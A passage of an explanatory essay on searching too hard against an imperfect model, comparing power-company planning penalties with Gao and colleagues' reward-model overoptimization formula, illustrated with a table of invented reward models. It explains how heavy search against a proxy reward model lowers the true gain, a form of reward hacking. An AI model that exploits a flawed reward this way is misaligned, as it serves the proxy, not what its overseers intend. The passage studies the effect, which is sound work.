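The penalty also applies to every unfamiliar plan, lean or not. A company that has never owned a battery has no records of running one, so its planner would penalize a plan to buy one. If λ is very high, the program copies what the operators did before, even where they should have had buffers but didn't.

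### Separating the two causes

Researchers can change the model while holding the search fixed, or the reverse, as Gao and colleagues did. But the effect of each depends on the other. In their formula, the part that reduces the gain is βd², which multiplies the model's weakness by the square of the distance searched. The table applies the formula to two invented reward models. Both have an α of 1, but the better one has half the β:

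| Answers searched | Gain with the weaker model (β = 0.25) | Gain with the better model (β = 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.9 |

Increasing the search from 150 answers to 22,000 reduces the gain by a quarter with the weaker model and increases it by a quarter with the better one. Someone who has searched 22,000 answers with the weaker model could improve the result by searching fewer answers or by switching to the better model. The loss therefore can't be divided into fixed shares caused by the model and by the search, although the better model would help more in this example.

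A defender of the better-model reply could say that searching too far is itself a modelling mistake, and this is right if the planner can measure how its model goes wrong. A planner who knew α and β would stop at d = α/(2β), where the gain is highest, so having more search available would never make it do worse. Gao and colleagues could measure these values because they had the large reward model to check against. A power company has no similar check for a freeze that comes once in 40 years, and it may not find out for decades that its search went too far.

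Such a company can still limit the search without knowing what its model gets wrong. It could consider only plans close to ones it has already run through a hard winter, or set a minimum reserve that the optimizer may not reduce. If its model is good, it will earn less than it would have without the limit, like the investors with long records who would have earned more by selling short.
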